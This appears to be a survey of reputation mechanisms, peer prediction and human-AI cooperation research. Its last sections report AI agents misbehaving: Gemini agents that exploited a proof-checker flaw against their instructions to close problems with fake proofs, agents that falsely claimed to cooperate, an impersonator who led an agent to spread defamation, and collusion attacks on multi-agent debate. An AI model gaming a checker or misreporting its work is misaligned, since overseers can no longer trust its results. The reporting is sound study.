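*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) treats the choice of measure as a trade-off between resisting spam and avoiding distortion of the ranking. It proves that Min-PPR, a variant of PageRank, does well on both. The method also calculates how valuable each account is to a spammer, so moderators could watch accounts such as B more closely. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead limits the damage that each malicious user can do, with a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at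 once. Because the limit applies to each user, the platform still needs a way to stop one person from creating 1,000 accounts.

### Paying raters when nobody can check

All of these measures depend on honest people taking the trouble to rate honestly. A platform can score weather forecasts against the weather, but many ratings have no public outcome to compare them with. Paying raters for agreeing with one another doesn't solve this. As Loiseau explains, a customer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded seller will expect others to report good ones, and will earn more by not reporting the bad one.

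Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) credits the scheme to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005). In Loiseau's example, half of all products are good. A rater has a positive experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. The chance that another rater has a positive experience is therefore 71% for someone whose own experience was positive and 54% for someone whose own experience was negative.

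The platform reads "good" as a forecast of 71% and "bad" as a forecast of 54%. It then charges the rater the negative logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the other rater's actual report:

| Report | Penalty if the other rater reports "good" | Penalty if the other rater reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| "Bad" | 0.62 | 0.77 |

After a negative experience, reporting "bad" costs a rater 0.69 on average and reporting "good" costs 0.76. After a positive experience, reporting "good" costs 0.60 and reporting "bad" costs 0.67. Nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. The platform can add a flat payment so that raters never lose money.

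When raters have to work for their information, those who do the work and report honestly score only slightly better than those who skip it. Suppose a rater needs 20 minutes to test an answer. A rater who tests and reports honestly incurs an average penalty of 0.632, while one who skips the test and always reports "good" incurs 0.656. To make testing worthwhile, the platform has to make one unit of penalty worth about 830 minutes of the rater's time. A single report can then change a rater's pay by the equivalent of more than 12 hours' work. Jurca and Faltings describe cheaper schemes, which use optimisation to find the smallest payments that work and compare each report with several others.

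### Agreement without information

Everyone reporting "good" without testing anything is also an equilibrium. Each rater's penalty is then only 0.34, and switching to "bad" would raise it to 0.62. Everyone reporting "bad" is another equilibrium, with a penalty of 0.77. Loiseau calls both outcomes less likely than honesty. That seems optimistic for universal praise, which carries about half the penalty of honesty and requires no testing. Raters who can talk to each other would find this equilibrium quickly.

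Fake identities can undermine the scheme without the honest raters' agreement. Suppose a share *z* of the other raters are fakes that always report "good", and the platform doesn't adjust its payments. A rater who finds a fault should then expect another rater to report "good" with probability *z* + 0.54(1 − *z*). Once this probability passes 63%, which happens when *z* is about 20%, even an honest rater earns more by hiding the fault.

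One response to collusion is to redesign the payments, as Jurca and Faltings set out to do in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*. Another is the Bayesian truth serum, which pays a bonus for answers that are more common than people predicted. If everybody reports "good" and everybody predicted that, nobody earns a bonus. Coordinated raters can still manipulate it by making false predictions. A platform could also include some answers whose quality it already knows, but it would then have to do some of the checking that the scheme was supposed to replace.

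AI raters can reach uninformative agreement without planning it. Two copies of one model may agree closely about how polished an answer looks. Peer prediction rewards that agreement as readily as agreement about whether the answer's code runs, and judging polish takes much less work.

### Letting the provider admit failure

Peer prediction works when everyone who rates a provider gets roughly the same quality, as users of one web service do. It may fail when the provider decides how hard to work for each client, because one client's experience then says little about another's. Jurca and Faltings propose a different mechanism for this case:

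1. The provider does the job and then has the chance to admit failure and refund the client.
2. If the provider claims success, the platform asks the client for a rating.
3. If the client reports failure, one of them must be lying. The provider suffers the bad rating and the client pays a small fine.

A returning client has a reason to complain despite the fine for doing so. Suppose the fine is equivalent to five minutes of the client's time and a bad answer wastes 120 minutes. Complaining is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one bad answer for every 24 complaints. The provider could lose the client's future business, so its best strategy is to work properly and admit the failures that still happen.

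This equilibrium isn't unique either. Clients without a better alternative may put up with occasional cheating and avoid the fine by saying nothing. Jurca and Faltings prove an upper limit on the share of false reports. The limit depends on how good the client's alternatives are and on how much it costs a client to become known as someone who always complains when cheated.

On a forum, the mechanism would let contributors mark an answer as untested before anybody rates it. However, a visitor who asks one question and never returns gains nothing by complaining and loses five minutes to the fine. A rival with 50 accounts could file 50 false complaints and lose only 250 minutes, which the rival may consider worthwhile. Jurca and Faltings offer only initial estimates of the damage that malicious clients can do.

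### Combining signals in a 2026 design

Each of these defences has a known way around it, so a platform might combine several. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) specifies one such platform, MagMell, where researchers publish papers openly and assess them afterwards. MagMell uses ten indicators in five families, one of which is bridging. An author's standing depends on the lowest score, not the average.

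Suppose a researcher scores 50 out of 100 both for endorsements and for trust from established scientists. Each batch of fake accounts adds 10 points to the endorsement score but takes 2 off the trust score, because the fakes have few links to real scientists. After five batches, the scores are 100 and 40, so their average has risen from 50 to 70 while their minimum has fallen from 50 to 40.

Prost proves a more general result for tricks whose effects add up in this way. If some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, the attacker's gain keeps growing as long as the model holds. Otherwise the gain can't exceed the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest honest scores, so a researcher with honest scores of 80 and 40 could gain at most 40 points. Taking the minimum therefore works only if the signals are hard to fake together. Likes and reposts from the same farm of fake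 accounts would rise together, so using both would add little protection.

Researchers in MagMell also stake some of their reputation on their assessments. They lose the stake if later evidence contradicts the assessment, and nobody else receives it. The system compares the time each assessment took with human reading speed. At 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour to read, so an assessment that arrives after five minutes can't come from a full reading. But a bot can wait half an hour, and Prost notes that such limits work only if extra accounts cost something.

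In simulations with synthetic data, fake accounts, collusion rings and floods of generated papers all lost rank when used on more than a small scale. This protection also made honest researchers' ranks reflect the quality of their work less closely. The system rarely settled criticism, because the evidence needed to decide who was right was seldom available. This is a serious weakness, since a critic who correctly identifies a bad paper may never be rewarded.

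Some of the filters also flag honest people. If each of five independent filters flags the most unusual 5% of accounts, about 23% of honest accounts will trigger at least one. Filters can also miss most of a large attack. If 30% of all accounts are fake, a filter that flags only 5% of accounts misses at least five-sixths of the fakes. Prost adds fixed limits to catch large groups, but these also produce false alarms.

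Prost acknowledges that nobody has built MagMell and that its effectiveness with real users is unknown. It depends on estimates of how each trick affects each signal, and these effects will change as attackers invent new tricks. Newcomers, researchers in small fields and people with novel ideas are the most likely to suffer from a low score on one indicator. An early version of the scoring ranked honest accounts largely by noise and made whitewashing advantageous for most of them.

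### How the assumptions differ from those of evolutionary models

The two traditions protect against different opponents, and each takes something on trust that the other questions.

| Model | What a dishonest person can do | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary models with a shared record | Help or refuse by a different rule | The observers, apart from random errors, and one account per person |
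| Friedman and Resnick | Cheat and return under a new name | The public history of every account |
| EigenTrust | Rate falsely, alone or in a group | The pre-trusted accounts |
| Peer prediction | Report anything | Enough of the other raters, and the platform's estimate of how often products are good |
| Jurca and Faltings | Cheat, lie about it or stay silent | Clients who expect to return |
| Prost | Combine any known tricks | Signals that no affordable mix of tricks can raise together |

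Nowak and Sigmund's condition for cooperation, *q* > *c*/*b*, can fail when new accounts are easy to open. Here *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and the condition assumes that donors help strangers. Someone who opens a new account for every question is always a stranger, so their *q* is zero and the condition fails for any *b* and *c*. A forum therefore has to decide how to treat unknown accounts before it applies simple standing or stern judging.

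Evolutionary models address how a community moves from one equilibrium to another, a question most of this work leaves out. Universal praise in peer prediction resembles universal defection in the donation game, since nobody can gain by being the only one to change. Equilibrium analysis can show that honesty and universal praise are both possible, but it can't predict which one raters will settle on, because that depends on how they learn. Volunteers may keep testing answers out of habit or pride when they no longer gain from it, while an AI agent trained to maximise its payments has no such reason to continue.

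## Mixed groups of people and AI: models and laboratory experiments

In evolutionary models, people gradually adopt whatever behaviour earns the most. An AI agent doesn't have to, because its operator can fix its rule so that it keeps refusing cheats even when refusing earns less. Alexandre Pires and Fernando Santos of the University of Amsterdam have modelled how a few such agents would change the behaviour of the people around them. The agents help a lot in the models, but experiments with real people are less encouraging.

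### A few agents that never switch

*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) starts with a population of 100 and a shared record. Some members are artificial agents that always act as discriminators. The others represent people, who can discriminate, help everyone or help nobody, and who tend to copy members with higher payoffs.

When help gives the recipient twice what the helper gives up, as when a 20-minute check saves the reader 40 minutes, a population without agents mostly settles on helping nobody. About five agents in every 100 members are enough to reverse this under the simple standing and stern judging rules. About 15 are needed when the recipient gains only 1.1 times what the helper gives up.

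The agents help with a problem that the stability proofs leave open, which is how an honest community gets started. Let *x* be the share of discriminators in a population where everyone else defects, and suppose that observers use stern judging without mistakes. A defector is in good standing only if the last person they refused was in bad standing. The share of defectors in good standing, *g*, therefore equals the share of the whole population in bad standing. A discriminator receives *bx* and spends *c*(1 − *g*), while a defector receives *bgx*. The discriminator's advantage is

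(1 − *g*)(*bx* − *c*),

which is positive only when *x* > *c*/*b*.

If *b* is twice *c*, discriminating is worthwhile only once discriminators make up half the population. Five agents are far short of that, but they never switch to defecting, so people always have some discriminators to copy. Because people in this model sometimes copy a member who earns less, the number of discriminators can slowly rise to that threshold. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, because the agents' refusals also reduce what defectors earn.

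Generous agents don't work. Agents that helped everybody were exploited by defectors and left people's own cooperation largely unchanged.

### The punishment dilemma

When opinions are private, observers may punish a donor for a justified refusal, a problem called the punishment dilemma. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, ask whether a single AI that deals with everybody could ease it. The AI might be a chatbot, or many agents sharing a database, so its copies never disagree. A share *τ* of each person's interactions is with the AI.

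People in this model judge one another by one of the four usual rules, but they judge the AI only by its actions, as in image scoring. Pires and Santos base this on earlier research that found people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their actions. People can't copy the AI, so it can influence them only through payoffs and reputations.

| Assessment rule | Discriminating agents, shared record | Discriminating AI, private opinions |
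|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Cooperation rises, then slips a little as agents are added | Rises steadily from a modest level |
| Simple standing | Nearly complete with about 5% agents | High even when few interactions are with the AI |
| Stern judging | Nearly complete with about 5% agents | Little change at first, then a sudden jump |
| Shunning | Little effect, unless people always think well of the agents | Little change at first, then a sudden jump |

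The jumps happen when helping everyone starts to give a higher payoff than helping nobody. Suppose people's opinions of one another are useless but the AI can always tell helpers from cheats. A helper then gets *τb* more than a cheat but loses *c*, so helping gives the higher payoff when *τ* > *c*/*b*. This has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's condition, with the AI's share of interactions in place of the chance of knowing a reputation. In the running example, where a check takes 20 minutes and saves 120, the AI would have to take part in more than one interaction in six. A real AI would need a larger share because it would make mistakes.

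More cooperation doesn't always come with more agreement. The AI reduced disagreement under simple standing and stern judging but increased it under shunning, where people had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad.

### Agents with other aims

The agents that succeed in these models are designed to be benevolent. Pires and Santos chose a rule that rewards cooperation, and no operator gains by changing it. When they programmed the agents never to help, a small number of them destroyed cooperation under every assessment rule, even when help was very valuable. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, sees this as a reason to worry about how resilient cooperation is.

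A dishonest operator would probably have its AI help selectively rather than refuse everybody. The condition *τ* > *c*/*b* applies to any behavior that the AI rewards, honest or not. Suppose an AI takes part in a third of all interactions and helps only people who praise its operator's software. Praise then brings an average of 40 minutes of help per question and takes almost no time to write.

Two features of the 2025 model would make a corrupt AI especially harmful. In its equations, the AI always counts itself as good, so it marks down anyone who refuses to help it, including people who have caught it cheating. And once the AI deals with people often enough, most of them stop refusing cheats themselves and leave that to the AI. If the operator then changed the AI's rule, few people would still refuse anyone.

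Neither model includes agents that lie about people or pretend to be human. On a platform, an operator could deploy agents that do both, and five fake accounts in 100 is not many.

### Language models as judges

An AI can also influence reputations without helping or refusing anyone, if people ask it what to think of others. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, on 43,200 short scenes each. In each scene, a donor helps a recipient or refuses to. The prompt stated whether the model already thought the recipient good or bad, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad".

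The models largely agreed about good recipients. All 21 approved at least 85% of the time when someone helped a good recipient, and all but one approved no more than 25% of the time when someone refused to help. The exception, Llama 2 7B, approved of almost everything. For bad recipients, the models' approval rates ranged from 27% to 100% for helping and from 1% to more than 80% for refusing.

In the running example, a donor who refuses to help a cheat saves 20 minutes. Under Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for a shared record, the donor also loses 120 minutes times the difference between the model's approval of helping someone bad and its approval of refusing them. Refusing is worthwhile only if that loss is less than 20 minutes.

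| Model | Approves of refusing someone good | Approves of helping someone bad | Approves of refusing someone bad | Closest assessment rule | Minutes lost by refusing a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Between image scoring and simple standing | 37 |
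| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | None | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing, loosely | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging | −67 (a gain) |

By this calculation, only three of the 21 models (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) would make it worthwhile both to check answers for honest people and to refuse cheats. Most of the others judge people too leniently for helping cheats or too harshly for refusing to.

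Pires and colleagues then modelled a population in which everyone adopts one language model's verdicts and a person who receives help gains five times what the helper gives up. With a shared record, cooperation was about 96% under pure stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models produced cooperation between 50% and 75%, and Llama 3.3 70B produced the most. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku still produced a moderate level.

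The private case best describes people who use different models, or who describe an incident differently to the same model. Changing the names in a description, and with them the apparent gender or region of the people involved, shifted average approval by up to nearly 10 percentage points. The kind of help requested made a larger difference, almost 40%, to whether the models excused a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation.

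Newer versions within a model family had generally moved from image scoring towards simple standing. But all 21 models are now old, and the trend may not have continued. The newer models that Wei and colleagues tested still made judgments close to image scoring unless the prompt guided them.

Pires and colleagues tried to improve the judgments of four of the models by testing four extra instructions. Asking a model to imagine itself as the donor, or to imagine everyone judging as it did, had different effects on different models. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, its approval of people who helped someone good fell from 85% to 2%. Another instruction focused on the purpose of the judgments, asking whether the verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection. It mostly made the models judge refusals to help more harshly.

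The fourth instruction set the goal of maximising cooperation and moved the models towards image scoring. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation slightly more often than it approved of helping them. In the running example, a donor who refused a cheat gained about 9 minutes' worth of standing without the instruction and lost about 51 minutes' worth with it. A platform with a shared record could weaken its own enforcement by giving its AI judge a goal that sounds sensible, such as maximising cooperation.

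### Generosity when people know about the bots

The models assume people treat an agent according to a fixed rule. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested how people actually treat bots when reputations are at stake. They ran two online experiments in the United States in 2024.

The first experiment had 2,192 participants, in groups of two people and two bots arranged in a ring. In each of 11 rounds, everyone could give up to 10 tokens to one neighbour, and any tokens given doubled in value. Before deciding, participants saw how much that neighbour had just given to somebody else. They also knew that the player who could give to them would see how much they gave. The bots gave each neighbour exactly as much as that neighbour had given.

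Half the groups knew which players were bots, and the others believed that everyone was human. Those who knew gave 0.54 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.73). The bots followed the same rule in both conditions, so the difference came from knowing about them. It appeared mainly among people whose recipient was a known bot. Knowing that a bot would decide their own reward made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They worried about their reputations as much as before, but they thought bots were less deserving of help.

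In the second experiment, 1,985 people each made 16 decisions about whether to give away one token, with no deception about who was a bot. When a third party would see the decision and could reward it, the odds of giving were four times as high as in private, so someone with a 50% chance of giving in private would have about an 80% chance. Reputation also increased giving to bots, but people remained much less generous to them than to other people.

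Participants also decided whether to reward somebody else's past conduct. The share who gave their token depended on what the recipient had done and to whom:

| What the recipient had done | Recipient is a person | Recipient is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused a person | 16% | 12% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 11% |

Helping a person raised a participant's chance of being rewarded by 52 percentage points, and helping a bot raised it by 41. A reward was worth two tokens, so giving one token returned an average of 1.04 tokens through reputation if the recipient was a person, but only 0.82 if it was a bot. Participants judged people who dealt with a bot a little as if the bot were in bad standing, though they still clearly preferred those who had helped it.

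Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) had found something similar in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. According to Harrell and Traeger's summary, people were less willing to punish someone for not sharing with a bot, and those who shared or punished earned less trust when bots were involved. Telling participants what others agreed was right could narrow the gap in trust, so part of the problem may be that people don't know what others expect.

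### Why the models and experiments disagree

Harrell and Traeger cite the 2024 model as one reason for using bots that reward generosity and punish selfishness. According to the models, adding such bots to a group should encourage giving. In the ring experiment, people gave less when they knew about the bots, but every group contained two bots, so the experiment measured only the effect of knowing about them. The bots could still have made giving higher in both conditions than in groups without bots, with a larger increase when people took them for human.

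Some evidence suggests that adding bots can help real people. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* describes games in which players with 30 units to share often couldn't repay several generous neighbours in full. Simple bots that gave little helped people match what they received.

The two lines of work also treat help given to AI differently. Pires and Santos mainly measure how much people help one another, and in the private model they don't count help given to the AI as a social benefit. Harrell and Traeger count tokens given to bots as generosity. They didn't tell participants what would happen to a bot's earnings, so some people may reasonably have thought those tokens were wasted. On a forum, checking an answer for an AI agent is similarly wasteful if nobody uses the answer, but not if the agent is working for a person.

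People may not make that distinction, however. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. The gap was nearly the same when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a human. A programmer who sends an AI agent to ask for a code review might therefore get a less favourable response than one who asks in person.

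How much people can see of one another's behaviour probably matters too. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three with one bot, labelled either human or AI. Each round, players chose how many of 100 tokens to put into a common pool, then saw only the group's total. The label made no detectable difference, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens. This result is reassuring about anonymous group work but not about reputation systems, which depend on showing who did what.

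Experience with AI partners might shrink the penalty. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 975 people chose between human partners and bots powered by a language model. People chose the bots less at first when they were told which partners were bots, but the bots gradually outcompeted the humans. Godazgar and colleagues found little change over ten rounds of their bargaining game. The difference makes sense if people learn from their partners' conduct, because the "AI" players in the bargaining game were people and behaved no better than the other players.

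The benefit of cooperation may matter most. Tokens only doubled in Harrell and Traeger's experiments, so a modest loss of reward made helping bots unprofitable. If the same percentages applied in the running example, reputation would return 62 minutes for helping a person and 49 for helping a bot, and both would be well worth the effort. The number of bots also matters. In the 2024 model, small numbers of agents that people always regarded as bad still increased cooperation, while larger numbers reduced it. Half the players in the ring were bots, compared with the 5% required in the model.

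### From tokens to knowledge

These experiments are better evidence of how people feel towards bots than of how they would treat AI contributors on a working platform. Harrell and Traeger paid participants $3 for a 15-minute session, plus a bonus of $1 to $4 based on one randomly chosen round. A maintainer deciding whether to spend an evening on a patch has more to lose, and may care less about who wrote it than about whether it works. The maintainer can also ignore the patch or work with someone else, whereas participants in the ring couldn't change partners.

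The bots in the ring were also very simple. Each appeared as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name, and it copied a number. It couldn't explain itself, do anything useful that a person couldn't, or build a record over years. People might see a capable AI contributor as more deserving of help or as more threatening, and the ring experiment can't show which.

Tokens are also much easier to judge than answers. Participants knew how many tokens another player had given, so an agent couldn't pass off a worthless contribution as a good one. The bots also couldn't file false reports about other players, and they could pass as human only where the experimenters had arranged it. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people became less trusting and cooperative when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when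 they weren't sure. An operator who expects this reaction has a reason to hide the AI, and a dishonest operator has the most to gain.

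## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The bots in the laboratory games with people mostly followed simple rules, but agents built on language models can write reports about one another, argue over an answer, share their work, and cheat in ways that nobody programmed. Researchers have studied groups of these agents in token games, in debates, on a live chat server, and in a shared library of mathematical proofs.

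### Gossip in the donation game

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built a system called ALIGN, in which language models play the donation game and gossip about one another. Each agent's instructions tell it to look after its own long-term payoff. A round has three steps:

1. Two agents meet. The donor reads the public log of gossip, consults its own memories, and decides whether to help.
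2. The recipient, who is the only witness, publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.
3. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a different partner. No pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly.

Zhu and colleagues first work out what purely self-interested players would do. If everyone knows when the game will end, a good reputation is useless in the last round, so everyone defects then. Players therefore have no reason to help in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Universal defection is the only equilibrium, even if everyone can see everything. It is also the only equilibrium in an endless game where nobody but the two partners learns what happened.

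Public gossip changes the endless game. Suppose donors help only those whom nobody has reported for defecting. With *γ* again standing for the weight an agent gives to a reward one round later, helping pays when

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

This is essentially the condition that Geng and colleagues found for agents that learn from their own rewards. ALIGN's agents had a *γ* of 0.99, so the conditions for cooperation were easy to meet.

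The proof assumes that recipients report truthfully. In this game they gain nothing by either telling the truth or lying, since they never meet the same donor again. A recipient who wanted a rival to fail would have a reason to lie, as in the models of gossipers with a stake in the outcome. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in the earlier models of gossip, so the theory can't predict whether real agents will cooperate.

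Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each:

| Model | Type | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
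| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The reasoning models followed the incentives more closely, refusing to help when a good reputation couldn't benefit them and mostly helping when it could. In games with a known end, they mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. An agent run for a single pull request is in a similar position, because it has no later rounds in which its reputation could matter, and a more capable model may be less likely to cooperate there.

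The averages for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 probably combine two different outcomes. Their results varied widely from run to run, but agents within a run earned almost equal amounts, as would happen if some groups settled on helping and others on universal defection. The scores also imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the experiment is better evidence of how cooperation starts than of whether it lasts. All eight models tested are now old.

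### Scripted liars

In one test of ALIGN, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less and less as reports about it built up. In another test, they added two colluding liars that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than the liars. Agents using the more capable models compared public reports with their own experience and discounted the false criticism.

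This is encouraging, but neither kind of attacker ever helped anyone, so each new partner of a colluding liar could truthfully report its behavior, and only its accomplice contradicted them. Two liars are also too few to outnumber honest gossipers. An attacker would do better to help nearly everyone, build a good reputation, and lie about only one competitor. The competitor could deny the charge but would have few witnesses.

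In a further variation, donors could publish true or false reports about their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly helped and mostly reported their conduct truthfully. Weaker models sometimes defected but reported that they had cooperated, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written gossip with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. When the instructions said that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models still cooperated less than they had with written gossip. Zhu and colleagues think that words help because they convey what the community expects as well as what happened. This is a reason for platforms to ask reviewers to explain their votes, though an explanation also gives a skilled liar more ways to mislead than a digit does.

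### Reputation in debates and task teams

Agents in ALIGN use reputation to decide whom to help. Reputation can also be used in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after reading the others', and then combine them by a vote. The vote can give more weight to agents with good records, but a dishonest agent can exploit this by earning a good record on purpose.

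*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents, three of them malicious, are asked for the centre of a circle. The seven honest agents answer correctly with (3, −1), and the malicious ones submit (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if each malicious agent has built up more than seven thirds of the weight of an honest agent.

MiniRep counters this by evaluating an agent's current answer as well as its past record. It checks how closely the answer agrees with the others, uses a small language model to assess whether it seems right, and searches for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that six copies of one model don't count as six independent opinions.

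The attackers in the tests were a fixed set of agents within each run, up to a set maximum, and they attacked in seven ways:

| What the attackers do | Variants |
|---|---|
| Agree on a wrong answer | Pick one at random, search for the most damaging one, or support the same wrong conclusion with different arguments |
| Build a good record first | Then attack on every task, or let only some of the group attack each time |
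| Slightly alter an honest answer | Change one arithmetic operation, or change one number or limit |

On a set of competition mathematics problems, MiniRep's answers were right 66.75% of the time without attackers and 61.95% with them. The best rival method reached 54.37% under attack. The rivals included EigenTrust, which weights each rater by that rater's own score. MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of the 112 combinations of attack, model mix and attacker placement.

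It assumes that each agent keeps one identity and that the platform knows which model each agent runs on. Both assumptions would be hard to satisfy on an open platform. An attacker who registered ten copies of one model under ten model names would escape the limit on copies. Agreement with other answers is also useful evidence only while most independent answers are honest.

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses reputation to assign work. A coordinating program splits a job into subtasks and tends to give each one to an agent with the right skills and a good record. An evaluation agent checks the results. The system then updates the working agent's score and records it on a blockchain, a ledger that is very hard to alter. In tests with malicious agents, some of which misbehaved persistently and others intermittently, DART contained 99.3% of their output and restored the success rate to 99.8%.

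Scores in DART depend largely on measured results such as success, quality and delay, so a malicious agent can't raise its allies' scores much by praising them. The evaluation agent is the obvious target, because if someone fools it, the blockchain will preserve the false score.

### A false report from a trusted account

Attackers on a live system can manipulate the agents that pass reports on, instead of lying under their own names. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) put six agents on a Discord chat server for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and instructions to help any researcher who asked. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to make the agents fail. In one case, an impersonator got an agent to spread a defamatory claim.

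The agent wasn't trying to harm the target and could have had a spotless record, in which case listeners who weigh gossip by the speaker's reputation would have trusted it. If the same impersonator deceived several agents, their reports would look like independent confirmation. This single case shows that rating the gossipers isn't enough, though it can't show how often such deception would work. Agents also have to verify who is giving them instructions, or attach evidence that readers can check.

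### A hundred agents and a shared library

In all of these tests, somebody chose the attackers in advance. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind assigned no attackers when they studied how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, but the agents began to cheat on their own. The technology site tbreak dates the resulting case study to 3 September 2026.

In one experiment, 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 71 problems written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions. Agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library for every agent to study and closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit.

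Every agent was told not to try to get around the checker, and that it would get no credit if it tried. Only the checker enforced this, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026).

After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the checker that let through files which didn't prove the stated problem. A file that exploited it went into the library like any other, and agents looking there for good techniques worked out how it had passed. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Anyone watching the totals would have had good reason to be suspicious, because the average time between proofs had fallen from 92 seconds to 48, even though the remaining problems included some that no mathematician had solved.

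Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how the researchers sorted the agents:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Went on working and never noticed |

Among the agents that noticed, nearly two thirds objected. The objectors had the same underlying model and core instructions as the exploiters, so the split came from assigned personalities, chance and what each agent happened to see. The same kinds of agent appeared in other independent runs.

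The converts' notes show two reasons for changing sides. One agent saw others cheat without consequences and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others kept losing problems to cheats while still working on real proofs. As in the donation game, honest agents did all the work and often got nothing, while cheats did very little and got the credit. Because each fake proof also closed a problem to honest agents, a rule they could otherwise have ignored became urgent.

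### Objections without consequences

One whistleblower checked the library and privately warned three other agents. Another reproduced the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a report and quit. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. None of this slowed the cheating enough to keep it from spreading to the remaining problems.

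Clark quotes the researchers' explanation that agents had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof or punish an offender. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. Some whistleblowers stopped working in protest, but this did not punish the exploiters. Withholding help, as discriminators do, deters a cheat only if the cheat needs that help, and the exploiters needed only the library and the checker. When honest agents stopped working, they also left the exploiters more problems to claim.

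The library in effect gave every accepted file a good mark that no later evidence could change. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That explanation fits the whistleblowers well, but it fits the exploiters less well because they broke a clear instruction without hesitation. Better institutions would have contained the exploiters' behaviour, but the lack of them doesn't explain it.

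Controlled experiments give stronger evidence than a single case study, which can't establish how much the library itself contributed to the spread. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 submissions. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a defective test. Their instructions prohibited getting around the test and allowed them to report the problem.

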